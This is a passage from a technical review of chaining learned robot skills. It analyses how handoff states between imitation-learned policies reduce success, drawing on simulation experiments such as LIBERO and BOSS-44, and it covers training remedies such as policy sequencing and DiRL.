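Compounding error is a reason to split long jobs. Under the quadratic bound, T²ε, one policy that runs for 1,000 steps has a bound of 1,000,000ε. For ten policies of 100 steps each, the bounds add up to 100,000ε, a tenth as much, provided that each policy starts from the states its demonstrator started from. The split limits how much imitation errors compound, but it introduces nine handoffs, and at each one the next policy may start from a state its demonstrator never started from.

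### Skills cut from full demonstrations and skills trained from resets

Whether a chain of perfect clones would work depends on how the developers collected the demonstrations. Rui and colleagues used recordings from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household jobs, in which a person steers the robot through a complete job. They cut the recordings into segments and trained skills on them. A segment for picking up a can begins where the person's approach to the can ended, so D for the pick-up skill consists of the person's handoff states. If the learned approach skill always ended as the person did, H would equal D, and the same would be true at each later handoff. In such a chain, H can differ from D only if a predecessor ends differently from the demonstrator.

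When skills are trained from separate resets, the states where one skill ends differ from the start from those where the next was trained to begin. Demonstrations for each LIBERO task begin from that task's own standard scene, not from the state left by finishing another task. Wagh et al. and Yang et al. both chained skills of this kind.

A chain can also contain both kinds of handoff. Suppose someone cuts skills from complete demonstrations and then runs them in an order that no demonstrator used. A handoff that occurred in the demonstrations behaves like the can example, while a new one behaves like the drawer and the plate.

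This distinction helps test Rui and colleagues' claim that handoff shift is "distinct from classic within-rollout compounding error". They argue that even a legitimate ending of one skill is out of distribution for the next, so the shift is between two policies instead of within one. That describes the potato and the open drawer exactly, but it fits their own skills less well, because a pick-up skill cut from a complete demonstration has been trained on the demonstrator's legitimate endings of the previous skill. The only endings new to it are those that pass the postcondition but that no person produced, such as stopping with the can in view but out of reach. Shifted gripper poses, displaced objects and off-angle camera views, which they list among the differences between chained and clean starts, could all be accumulated departures from what the demonstrator did. Their isolated test also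 suggests this, since most skills did well when started from the demonstrators' own segment boundaries.

The claim has some merit even for their system. A single cloned policy for the whole job doesn't need a rule for when one part ends. In the chain, a vision-language model checks the camera images every 200 simulator steps to determine whether the current skill has finished, so even a skill that copied every action perfectly could hand over earlier or later than the person did. The program that directs the skills can also retry or change the plan, which may run skills in an order absent from the recordings. So part of the shift probably comes from the rules for stopping and ordering skills, which the theory of compounding error doesn't cover.

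Wagh and colleagues, who use the more traditional label "covariate shift", studied the chains in which the shift can occur without any error. The label is still correct, because covariate shift can come from an intended change to the scene as well as from compounding error. The two papers therefore differ mainly in terminology.

More clean demonstration segments could make the predecessors end more like the person, which would bring H closer to D, although Rui and colleagues have doubts about adding them. More demonstrations don't have this benefit when the skills come from separate resets, because even a perfect drawer skill leaves the drawer open. A developer who doesn't know which case applies could have a person steer the robot through the predecessor's part and then start the learned successor. If the successor now works, the predecessor's departures from the demonstrator caused the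 failure. If it still fails in the same way, better imitation by the predecessor is unlikely to help.

### A ten-skill example

Some invented figures show how much a modest share of unfamiliar handoffs can matter. Suppose a skill succeeds 98% of the time from states inside the region where its developers tested it and 15% of the time from states outside, and that 80% of handoffs land inside. Its in-chain success rate is

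0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.814

If the same figures apply to all ten skills, the chain succeeds in 0.814¹⁰, or about 13%, of runs. If every skill started inside its tested region, the figure would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. (Letting only the first skill always start inside raises the 13% to 15%.)

| Change to the example | Success per skill | Success over ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 13% |
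| No failures inside the tested region | 0.830 | 16% |
| 90% of handoffs land inside instead of 80% | 0.897 | 34% |
| 60% success outside instead of 15% | 0.904 | 36% |
| All handoffs land inside | 0.980 | 82% |

Making every skill perfect inside its tested region gains only about three percentage points, while halving the share of handoffs that land outside that region gains more than twenty. A developer who watched only the isolated success rates would see only the first improvement.

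The calculation assumes that handoffs are independent, so if the chain has succeeded so far, the next handoff has an 80% chance of landing inside the tested region, wherever earlier ones landed. This may not hold in real chains. Suppose something about the initial scene puts 20% of runs outside the region at every handoff, while the other 80% never leave it. The first skill still succeeds 81.4% of the time. But the runs outside the region soon fail, and nearly all the survivors are runs that stay inside, so the chain succeeds in 0.80 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 65%, of runs. If disorder instead builds up as the chain goes on, the share landing inside falls and even 13% is too high.

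### What newer theory changes about long tasks

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of the difficulty the quadratic bound suggests for behaviour cloning on long tasks comes from how the older analysis measures error. The paper studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the policy assigns a lower probability to the demonstrator's action. Summed over an episode, this loss measures how improbable the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions is under the policy, so training fits complete episodes instead of isolated steps.

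The older analysis limits the error rate per step and then multiplies by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues directly limit the chance that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode. Up to their first disagreement the two produce the same episode, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. The usual penalty for moving from the demonstrator's states to the clone's disappears. For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected total reward falls short by at most

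8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T doesn't appear. For a task that succeeds or fails, R is 1, so by this bound a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T and the shortfall grows linearly instead of quadratically. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory, since the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

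The guarantee describes how error grows, but it is little use for choosing how many demonstrations to collect. With a million candidate policies, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,800 demonstrations, whereas LIBERO provides 50 per task.

The result also requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own and that the policy use the same parameters throughout the task. With separate parameters for every step, a factor of T returns. A chain in which each skill has its own network, like those of Wagh and colleagues, lies between these cases, and the same reasoning suggests that the number of demonstrations it needs would grow with the number of skills. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, and if there are also rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations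 needed again grows quadratically with T.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, labels on the learner's own states have no general advantage over cloning with the logarithmic loss. The proof assumes that the clone and the demonstrator start from the same distribution, so the result improves the first term of the formula for chains but doesn't change the distance between H and D. It therefore doesn't weaken the case for labels on handoff states.

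Later work identifies settings in which interaction does help. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that cannot copy the demonstrator's behavior in every situation, for example because a person perceives things that the robot's sensors miss. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it can't learn from demonstrations alone which ones it can recover from.

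*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who replaces the intended action with a random one in a fraction η of steps. To match the intended behavior from recordings alone, a learner needs a number of recordings that grows as (1 − η)^−(T + 2), where T is the number of steps in the task. At a slip rate of 1%, this factor is about 2.8 for a 100-step task and about 155 for a 500-step task. If the learner can query the same imperfect demonstrator about states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only with the square of T. The experiments use language models and arithmetic, so whether human slips in robot demonstrations follow this pattern is untested. If they do, that would be another argument for short skills.

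### Continuous actions and small differences at the start

The earlier bounds depend on how often the clone's action equals the demonstrator's, but robot actions are usually continuous quantities such as joint movements. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a clone may get ever closer to a continuous action without ever matching it exactly. The rate of exact disagreement then stays at 100%, which makes the bounds useless.

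Simchowitz and colleagues then construct control problems in which tiny errors grow exponentially, even though the effect of any push fades quickly both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator is in control. There are two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and the learner has too little data to identify which one it is controlling. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system steady but not the other one. Applying no control would keep both steady, but it would imitate the demonstrator badly. A clone that imitates well therefore risks making the actual system unstable, and small errors then grow. For smooth, deterministic clones, meaning those whose single action changes gradually with the state, the error during use after T steps can be at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the error on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130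 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. These specially constructed cases prove that such growth is possible, but not that it is usual.

Two common remedies avoid the construction. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, accumulated less error than ordinary cloning in simulations of the hard case. Action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation, reduced the error further. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep a clone stable if the system is stable when left alone. They also recommend adding noise while the demonstrator acts, so that the recordings include corrections in the directions where errors would grow.

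It is not settled how much of chunking's success on real tasks this explains. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking on 90 LIBERO tasks with policies that choose one action at a time from an observation several steps old. These delayed policies did as well as chunking or better. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that less compounding error is part of the benefit, and that chunking also acts like an average over several policies. Policies that turn continuous actions into discrete tokens can have a related weakness. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), some learned tokenizers give small errors on the demonstrator's states but much larger ones when the policy runs, while simple binning keeps the two comparable.

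The effect of a handoff on a chain depends largely on whether the next policy corrects or enlarges a small difference in its starting state. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, in which two runs that start apart and receive the same inputs must converge, with the gap after t steps at most Cρᵗ times the initial gap, for some C and some ρ below 1. If a skill and its robot had this property, an arm that began two centimetres from its usual pose would soon return to near the demonstrated path, and that part of the handoff shift would hardly matter. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) suggests that developers can't count on this stability. In measurements on chunked policies, few states were clearly stable, and growing errors were common among the states where the growth rate could be determined. The paper concludes that recovery needs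 explicit training on disturbed states.

Even a policy trained in this way would correct only differences that its own movements can remove. An open drawer stays open until something pushes it, so two kitchens that differ in whether the drawer is open do not become more alike while the arm moves a plate. The stability condition fails for the drawer's position, however well the policy controls the arm.

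## How much success is lost in chains, and what in the state causes it

Researchers can measure how much handoffs reduce success by running the same skills alone and in a chain, with no further training in between. Five simulation studies from 2025 and 2026 make some version of this comparison, and their results depend heavily on the design. In one, a skill's success rate falls by 84 percentage points if the arm stays where the previous skill left it, but by only 15 if the arm first returns to its standard pose.

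### A single change to the scene

The simplest design changes one thing in a skill's usual scene and runs the skill again. Yang and colleagues used it to study observation space shift, which they define in terms from task planning. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no property of the state, such as whether the potato is in the bowl. A planner describes each skill by its preconditions (predicates that must hold before it can run) and its effects (predicates it changes). A predicate on neither list is irrelevant to the skill. Observation space shift occurs when an earlier skill changes an irrelevant predicate, the cameras pick up the change, and the next policy does worse because of it. The potato is an example, because a planner's description of moving the bowl doesn't include the bowl's contents.

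The test used 44 single-skill tasks from LIBERO. A program made one random change to each scene, such as moving or adding an object, changing a fixture (for example, opening a drawer), or putting one object inside another. Yang and colleagues then measured the drop in each policy's success rate between the original and changed scenes as a percentage of the original rate, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% drop. No earlier skill runs in this test, so a predecessor's mistakes don't affect the comparison, but the test uses the changed scenes in place of real handoff states.

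They tested three behaviour-cloning networks and OpenVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, and reported average drops in success of 67%, 35%, 34% and 54%. Each average covers only the tasks on which that method did worse in the changed scene, so it overstates the typical effect. On the other tasks, success stayed the same or rose. The average drop over all 44 tasks is therefore at most the published drop multiplied by the share of tasks on which the method did worse. The fourth column below gives this limit.

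| Method | Tasks that got worse | Average drop on those tasks | Average drop on all tasks is at most | Success rate in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, recurrent network | 68% | 67% | 46% | 25% |
| Cloning, convolutional network with transformer | 66% | 35% | 23% | 67% |
| Cloning, vision transformer | 50% | 34% | 17% | 74% |
| OpenVLA | 66% | 54% | 36% | 54% |

Leaving out the tasks that improved also makes random variation look like a loss. Even if a change had no effect, some tasks would look worse by chance because the number of trials is limited, and averaging over those tasks alone would show a drop. The vision transformer did worse on half of its tasks, which is roughly what chance would produce. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the recurrent network, which did worse on two thirds of the tasks and lost two thirds of its success on them.

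With two or three changes to a scene, more tasks got worse, and the average drop on those tasks rose above 50%. This matters for chains because the changes left by earlier skills accumulate.

Yang and colleagues also ran ten real chains of three skills, returning the robot to a neutral pose after each skill. Success usually fell far below the product of the skills' isolated success rates. A favourable handoff can lift a skill above its isolated rate, so this product is not the upper bound they call it. The comparison also can't show a loss when a policy is very weak. On some chains the recurrent network's isolated rates already multiplied to zero, so its measured loss was zero.

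### One handoff and two

Zhang and colleagues ran one skill and then tested a second from the state the first left behind. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks allow 90 ordered pairs, and they used the 64 whose goals involve different objects or parts. They saved the complete simulator state at ten handoffs for each pair, 640 in all, so that they could rerun the second skill from the same state, with the same random noise in the policy, and change one thing at a time. The policy, π0.5, succeeded 98.0% of the time in isolation and 14.2% of the time from the handoff states. Returning the arm to its home position raised the success rate from those states to 82.8%.

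The remaining 15 points of loss come mostly from open drawers. A drawer was open at 140 of the 640 handoffs. At the other 500, the policy succeeded 92.0% of the time after re-homing, so the overall figure implies a success rate of about 50% with a drawer open. Handoffs with an open drawer therefore account for roughly 70 of the 110 failures, and the average loss would have been much smaller in a kitchen without drawers. The experiment leaves out pairs of goals that share an object, such as filling a bowl and then carrying it.

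Wagh and colleagues studied chains of three skills drawn from the 44 tasks of Yang and colleagues, which Wagh's group calls BOSS-44. Each skill had its own cloned policy, and the simulator returned the arm to its home position at both handoffs. Each chain ran for 20 episodes on each of five sets of initial states. The first skill succeeded in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. In isolation, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average, and multiplying their isolated rates predicts that about 49% of runs would complete all three.

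By that estimate, weaknesses that the skills already have in isolation would lower success by about 51 points, and handoffs would lower it by another 41. The split is rough because the 79% is an average over 13 skills, and the chains don't use them all equally often. Four of the skills never failed in isolation, while one, putting a wine bottle on a rack, succeeded only 35% of the time. The loss is clearer in a single chain, in which the robot opens a drawer, puts a bowl on a plate, and then puts a bowl on the cabinet. The isolated success rates for these skills multiply to between about 40% and 70%, depending on the scene, but the measured success rate for the chain was 0%.

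Wagh and colleagues ran twenty chains with unaided policies and kept the ten whose success rates were 30% or less. The average success rate was 7.6% for those ten and 28.6% for all twenty, which implies about 50% for the ten they set aside. They fixed the cutoff before testing any repair, so the selection doesn't favour their repair system, but it does make 7.6% a poor guide to how often an ordinary chain succeeds.

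Handoff losses can also be very small, as in the reach, grasp and lift chain of Nouri and colleagues, who trained the later skills on real handoff states. Random variation between training runs affected success more than the handoffs did. Of the 15 sets of skills they trained, two succeeded in all 30 of their test runs and the worst succeeded in 67%. A single policy trained on the whole task averaged 91.4% success, against 85.8% for the chain, although one of its 15 training runs produced a policy that never succeeded.

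### Complete household jobs

Rui and colleagues tested much longer chains, using BEHAVIOR-1K jobs such as making popcorn and putting shoes on a rack. To test a skill in isolation, they loaded a snapshot from the start of the relevant segment of a human demonstration and ran only that skill. The snapshots came from the same versions of the jobs as the chained runs, so both tests used the same rooms and objects.

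Most skills did well from the snapshots:

- picking up an object: 28 of 29
- moving to an object: 27 of 35
- placing an object in a container: 11 of 13
- turning on a switch: 7 of 8
- opening a door: 7 of 7
- placing an object on a surface: 6 of 6
- closing a door: 4 of 6

These rates range from 77% to 100%, except for closing doors, at 67%. The samples are small. For six successes in six attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%. Pooling all the tests gives 90 successes in 104, or 87%.

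In the chained runs, the program directing the skills could retry a skill or change the plan. Rui and colleagues ran each of ten jobs three times and measured how much of a reference plan the robot completed. It completed 19.5% on average, with results ranging from 50% for turning on a radio, a four-step job, to 0% for hiding Easter eggs.

It would be a mistake to set 19.5% directly against 87%, because even skills that lost nothing at handoffs would leave long plans unfinished. Suppose that every step succeeded 87% of the time and that the first failure ended the run. For plans of these lengths, which have between 4 and 26 steps, the robot would complete about 45% of the steps on average. The real runs did less than half as well as that, even though the robot was allowed to retry. (The estimate gives every step the same success rate, and some of these jobs may rely more on the harder skills.)

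Counting individual attempts gives a closer comparison. In the one round of ten runs that Rui and colleagues analysed in detail, 100 of 232 skill attempts (43%) succeeded. This figure somewhat understates the chain's performance, because a stuck robot keeps adding failed attempts. The robot failed in 31 of 44 attempts while moving boxes to storage.

The standards of success also differ. In the isolated tests, a vision-language model judged the result and people reviewed its decisions. In the chained runs, a model judged each attempt, and moving to an object counted only if the robot ended within reach of it. The 19.5% figure comes from one person who watched the videos and gave no credit for valid steps outside the reference plan. The simulator's goal test decided whether a whole job had succeeded, and in the analysed round it passed one job in ten. A robot could go through the full radio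 sequence without the simulator registering the radio as on. Stricter scoring may therefore explain some of the gap between 87% and the chained results, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since two people who checked a sample of the model's failure decisions agreed that 20 of 21 were real failures.

Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts by type. In 58 the robot got to the right place but failed to grasp, operate or position something. In 37 it couldn't see the target or went for the wrong object, and in 35 it stopped too far away. These labels come from the model's stated reasons and describe how an attempt failed, but don't identify what in the starting state caused the failure. Identifying the cause would require restoring part of the state and running the skill again, which the setup for live chained runs didn't allow.

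### Resetting one part of the state at a time

Zhang et al. and Wagh et al. both ran that kind of experiment. In LIBERO-Goal, Zhang et al. started from the 640 re-homed handoff states and tested two further changes separately. In one, they hid leftover objects from the cameras but kept them solid, so the policy couldn't see the open drawer but the arm could still hit it. In the other, they moved the leftover objects back to their usual places, which removed them from both the image and the arm's path.

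In BOSS-44, Wagh and colleagues waited until a monitor detected that a skill had stalled, then moved selected parts of the simulated scene back to their usual positions and let the skill continue. They reset the arm, the drawers, and what they call secondary objects, which are objects that earlier skills have displaced and the current skill doesn't handle. They ran each condition 100 times, and the starting figure in this experiment was 9.8% instead of 7.6%.

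| Condition | LIBERO-Goal: second skill succeeds | BOSS-44: all three skills succeed |
|---|---|---|
| State as the previous skill left it | 14.2% | not tested |
| Arm re-homed at the handoff | 82.8% | 9.8% |
| Leftover objects also hidden from the cameras | 84.5% | not tested |
| Arm reset again after a stall | not tested | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers reset after a stall | not tested | 21.2% |
| Arm and secondary objects reset after a stall | not tested | 26.8% |
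| Arm and scene reset | 92.8% | 51.8% |
| Skills in isolation | 98.0% | about 49% (rates multiplied) |

Resetting the arm recovered 68.6 points in LIBERO-Goal but only 3.4 in BOSS-44, a gain within the range of chance. The BOSS-44 simulator had already re-homed the arm at every handoff, so a second reset could only undo what the stalled skill had done since then. Wagh and colleagues conclude that the robot's configuration is not the bottleneck. That is right for chains that already re-home the arm, but the LIBERO-Goal result suggests that the arm's pose can be the largest problem in chains that don't.

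Re-homing also changes the joint readings that the policy receives, the view from any wrist camera, and the path the arm must take to reach its target. The 68.6 points can't be divided among these changes. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test restoring the scene while leaving the arm where it was, so the share of the loss attributed to the arm could depend on the order of the resets.

In BOSS-44, drawers and secondary objects matter most in combination. Compared with resetting the arm alone, also resetting the drawers adds 8.0 points to the success rate, and also resetting the secondary objects adds 13.6. If these gains added up, resetting both would bring the chain to about 35%, but the full reset brought it to 51.8%. An excess like this makes sense when a run needs several things to go right. If an open drawer blocks one skill and a misplaced bowl spoils another, the run still fails when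 only one of them is fixed. Multiplying the two improvements gives 43%, which accounts for about half of the excess.

The problem was usually something that the next skill did not need to touch, rather than the object it had to handle. That object was typically within a centimetre of its usual position, and the robot had dropped something beyond recovery in only 2 of 10,036 recorded states.

### Blocked paths and unfamiliar images

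An open drawer can make a skill fail because the arm hits it or because the camera image confuses the policy. The LIBERO-Goal experiment points strongly to collisions. Hiding the leftover objects from the camera raised success by only 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.9), and the arm still hit them in 17.0% of runs, compared with 17.8% before. Physically putting them back raised success by 10.0 points and cut collisions to 2.0%. When the plate skill followed the drawer skill, the arm hit the hidden drawer in all ten runs, and all ten runs succeeded when the drawer was shut.

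The effect of the drawer also depends on where the arm goes. Of the nine skills that can follow opening the middle drawer, five succeeded in at most four runs out of ten, while three succeeded in at least nine. With the drawer shut again, all nine succeeded in nine or ten. Zhang and colleagues could also predict collisions from a map of the space that the arm sweeps through when a skill succeeds in isolation. Given one handoff that led to a collision and one that didn't, the predicted risk was higher for the collision about 95% of the time. That accuracy would be hard to explain if the policy changed its path when it saw an obstacle, so it apparently repeats the movement it learned whether or not something is in the way.

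Still, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the images. The confidence interval extends to 3.9 points, about a quarter of the loss that remains after re-homing. Hiding an object is also different from showing it in its familiar place, so the altered image may itself have been unlike the images the policy was trained on. The experiment also didn't test leftover objects that appear in the image but that the arm can pass through, which would show how much the image matters when nothing blocks the arm. If some runs fail both because the arm hits the drawer and because the image leads the policy to choose wrong actions, hiding the drawer from the image would not be enough to make them succeed.

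The BOSS-44 resets can't show whether a skill fails because the image has changed or because an object is in the way, since moving an object changes both the image and the available space. Wagh and colleagues describe the failures as observation space shift, but a stalled robot may have stopped because the policy no longer recognised the scene or because the arm was pushing against a drawer. They also gave the policy eight attempts from handoff states, and all eight failed, whereas at least one in eight succeeded from a clean start. A different type of network trained on the same demonstrations also failed from those handoff states. These results make bad luck and a poor choice of network unlikely explanations, but either a blocked path or an unrecognisable image could produce them.

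The definition of observation space shift has a similar gap. It counts a predicate as irrelevant if the planner's description of the skill omits it, and these descriptions usually omit the arm's path. An open drawer therefore counts as irrelevant to pushing a plate, even though it can block the arm and make the push fail. Yang and colleagues found that larger visual changes did more harm, but changes that alter more of the image also tend to take up more physical space, so some of the harm may come from obstruction.

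Two findings suggest that changes in the image hurt weaker policies more. Moving loose objects did little damage in LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 still succeeded 92.0% of the time, but in BOSS-44 secondary objects mattered at least as much as drawers. The small cloned policies in BOSS-44 may be more easily confused by a bowl in an unexpected place. However, the LIBERO-Goal table is also sparse, so a displaced object is less likely to be in the way. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the recurrent network lost far more than the other cloned policies after the same kinds of scene change. If obstacles alone had caused the failures, the losses might have been more similar, although different networks can also move the arm along different paths. Large pretrained models are not necessarily robust either, since OpenVLA lost more than two of the smaller networks did.

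For a strong policy whose arm has returned home, collision is a better-supported explanation than visual shift. The question is still open for small cloned policies, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that visual shift may affect narrower policies more. Running the BOSS-44 policies with the leftover objects hidden would test this directly. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested one policy in one simulated kitchen, and they plan to repeat the diagnosis with another policy and in more cluttered scenes.

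### What a full reset leaves unexplained

Restoring both the arm and the scene should in principle return a skill to its isolated success rate. In LIBERO-Goal, doing so brought success to 92.8%, leaving 5.2 points of the original 83.8-point loss unrecovered. Collisions with leftover objects can explain at most 2.0 of those points. A small error in the arm's return to its standard pose may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues use this error as one input when predicting whether a skill will succeed, so the arm evidently doesn't always return exactly.

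With a full reset in BOSS-44, the chain's success rate was 51.8%, slightly above the 49% that the isolated rates predict. In the main experiment with full resets, the second skill succeeded in 75% of the runs that reached it and the third in 77%, both close to the isolated average of 79%. Most of the remaining failures therefore look like ordinary failures of mediocre skills, which better handoffs alone would not remove.

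This agreement may make the reset look slightly more effective than it is. A skill that stalled got up to two resets and could try again after each, which the isolated test didn't allow. Extra attempts with only the arm returned home raised the chain's success rate from 7.6% to 12.9%, so retrying helps even without the full reset. Over all twenty chains, the full reset raised success from 28.6% to 60.0%. The implied gain is about 19 points for the ten chains outside the selected group, compared with 44 for the ten inside it.

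### Measurements on real robots

There is much less evidence from real robots, because the available studies report how skills perform in chains without testing the same skills alone. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a vision-language model plans a job and calls separately trained skills. On a real two-armed mobile robot, they recorded how often each skill succeeded once the robot had reached that step. Moving and placing an object on a surface always succeeded, placing one in a container succeeded 95% of the time, picking up 70%, and pouring 50%.

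Without success rates for each skill in isolation, we can't tell how much of this a handoff caused. Pouring, for example, succeeded 50% of the time, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues trace its failures to a clear glass that the robot could hardly make out against a bright table. The glass would cause trouble in an isolated test as well, so the low rate may not reflect a large handoff loss.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe one clear handoff failure, though it comes from their simulated runs. The robot picked up a can but finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin. The next skill started from that pose and couldn't bring the can over the opening. The system's check had passed the pick-up because the robot was holding the can. The paper lists this kind of mismatch as one of four types of failure but doesn't give a rate for it.

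Their real-robot results also show that a chain can beat a single policy despite its handoffs. With the same 100 demonstrations per job, one π0.5 policy for each complete job succeeded in 10% of runs, while the skill-based system succeeded in 32.5%. The skill-based system could also check its work and change its plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the job or the success lost at the handoffs.

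*ReSkill* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on handoff failures for a different robot. The robot completed 62 of 80 trials (77.5%) across eight tasks, compared with 90% in a simulated reconstruction of the same scenes. Perception and handoff failures together account for ten of the 18 failed trials, so handoffs caused at most 12.5% of all trials to fail, and possibly far fewer.

Wagh and colleagues ran 45 trials with π0.5 on a real arm, but they designed the trials to test their monitor and repair system, not to compare skills alone and in chains. The strongest measurements of handoff loss therefore all come from simulators, where researchers can save a scene, change one part of it and replay the same attempt. Zhang and colleagues plan to extend their test to a real two-armed robot that checks for obstacles with a depth camera.

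## Training skills to fit each other at the handoff

Developers can reduce handoff failures by training the successor to work from the states it will start from in the chain, or by training the predecessor to stop in states from which the successor already works. Reinforcement-learning experiments in simulation support both approaches. Giving policies trained by behavior cloning more varied demonstrations has helped much less.

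### Starting the successor where the predecessor stopped

The simplest method, *policy sequencing*, changes only the successor. Lee et al. and Nouri et al. both credit it to *Learning to Dress*, a 2018 computer-graphics paper in which Alexander Clegg and colleagues simulated people putting on clothes. Developers train the predecessor, run it many times, and then train the successor from the states where the successful runs ended. This makes the successor's training start distribution, D, match its handoff distribution, H, so a test that draws its starts from D also estimates the in-chain success rate.

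The version that Nouri and colleagues published in 2026 works as follows:

1. Train the first skill from the job's own starting states until it passes a stopping rule.
2. Run the trained skill 500 times without random exploration. Each time it meets its postcondition, save the complete state of the simulator at that moment.
3. Train the next skill from states drawn at random from this pool, each with the same probability.
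4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later skill.

For their chain of reaching, grasping and lifting, the stopping rule required a success rate of at least 95% in three consecutive evaluations of 30 episodes each. Reaching took about 132,000 training steps on average, grasping 47,000 and lifting 16,000, for a total of 195,000. A single policy that learned the whole task took 292,000, excluding the one training run that never met the stopping rule. The saving doesn't come only from splitting the task, because each skill also had its own reward and a fixed script closed the gripper once the grasping policy had lined it up.

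Nouri and colleagues then froze the three skills and trained a fourth, which places the cube on top of another cube. They collected its starting states by running the frozen chain in the new scene. In 450 test runs, the chain delivered the cube to the placing skill 385 times (85.6%), and 322 of those runs (83.6%) finished the stack, an overall success rate of 71.6%. The old skills did almost exactly as well as they had without the second cube, although this test allowed them to retry. The placing skill caused about half of the failures, mostly by running out of time, which suggests that starting from the right states doesn't by itself make a difficult skill reliable.

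Their navigation experiment used a looser version of the method, in which Nouri and colleagues worked out from the floor plan where each skill would stop instead of storing states. During training, the door-crossing skill always started from the cell in front of the door, where the preceding skill stops. The GoTo skill started from random free cells in a room, so it only sometimes started in the cell just inside a doorway. The chain still had a 55.5% success rate on new layouts, compared with 2.0% for a single policy with five times as much training.

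Training from end states can help only if the handoffs were causing failures. Harish (2023), in *Skill Chaining for Long Horizon Rearrangement*, fine-tuned skills already trained to move household objects in a simulator. Each later skill started from the end states of the earlier ones and kept its original reward. When the robot had to rearrange two objects, this improved performance by up to 17% over the original skills, but it brought no improvement in layouts where handoff problems may have been absent. Harish also points out that an early skill can knock over something that a later skill needs. Policy sequencing doesn't train the early skill to avoid this, because that skill's reward doesn't depend on what happens next.

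### Choosing a route while training its skills

The DiRL algorithm (Jothimurugan et al., 2021) extends the idea to tasks that a robot can complete in more than one way. The user describes the task in a small logical language, with phrases for achieving a condition, keeping another true throughout, doing subtasks in sequence, and doing either of two subtasks. A program turns this description into a graph. Each node is a region of the state space, such as all the positions in one room, and each arrow is a subtask that takes the robot from one region to another.

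In their main example, a simulated robot starts in the bottom-left room of nine. It has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then go to the top-right room, avoiding an obstacle on the way. The graph contains both routes, but the building has no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. The algorithm has to discover this:

1. Starting from the initial region, train one policy for each arrow that leaves it.
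2. Run each new policy to estimate its probability of success, P, and give its arrow a length of −log P.
3. Of the regions whose outgoing arrows are still untrained, pick the one with the shortest total length from the start. This is the rule that Dijkstra's algorithm uses to find shortest routes on a map.
4. Run the policies along the shortest route to that region and collect the states in which successful runs enter it.
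5. Train a policy for each arrow that leaves the region, using the collected states as starting states.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the region picked in step 3 completes the task, then return the policies along the route to it.

Suppose the robot reaches the top-left room in 90% of runs and the bottom-right room in 95%. The lengths are then 0.105 and 0.051, so DiRL first extends the route through the bottom-right room. The policy it trains from there to the top-right room nearly always fails, so that arrow becomes very long. DiRL then goes back to the top-left room and trains the next policy from the states in which the robot arrives there. If that policy succeeds 90% of the time, the finished route is 0.211 long.

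Theorem 4.2 in the paper gives the meaning of this length. For a route ρ with total length c(ρ),

P(task succeeds) ≥ exp(−c(ρ))

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.81. The exponential turns the sum of logarithms back into the product of the policies' success probabilities, as in the exact chain rule. The theorem is an inequality because a run that misses part of the planned route may still complete the task another way.

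The product is a valid guarantee because each policy starts from the same distribution of states in training and in use. DiRL fixes the earlier part of the route before it trains a policy, so it can sample H directly. In a simulated building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned good policies for all five of a series of increasingly complex tasks, while no rival method succeeded beyond the second. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of arrows. DiRL also did better than the rivals on pick-and-place tasks with a simulated robot arm.

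Training matches use only on the route that DiRL returns. If someone reuses the policy for leaving the top-left room in a task that enters the room from the other side, H changes and the guarantee no longer applies. The skills would then need to be retrained, or at least retested, in the new order.

Even for a single job, DiRL may miss the best route. Ordinary shortest-route planning assumes that the length of a road doesn't depend on how the traveller reached it, but a skill's chance of success does depend on how the robot reached its starting point. Suppose one way into a kitchen succeeds in 95% of runs but leaves the robot behind the table, where the next skill can succeed only half the time. Another way in succeeds in 90% of runs and leaves the robot by the counter, where the next skill succeeds 99% of the time. DiRL keeps the first way in because it is more likely to succeed, so its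 overall success rate is about 48% when 89% was possible. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic in this setting.

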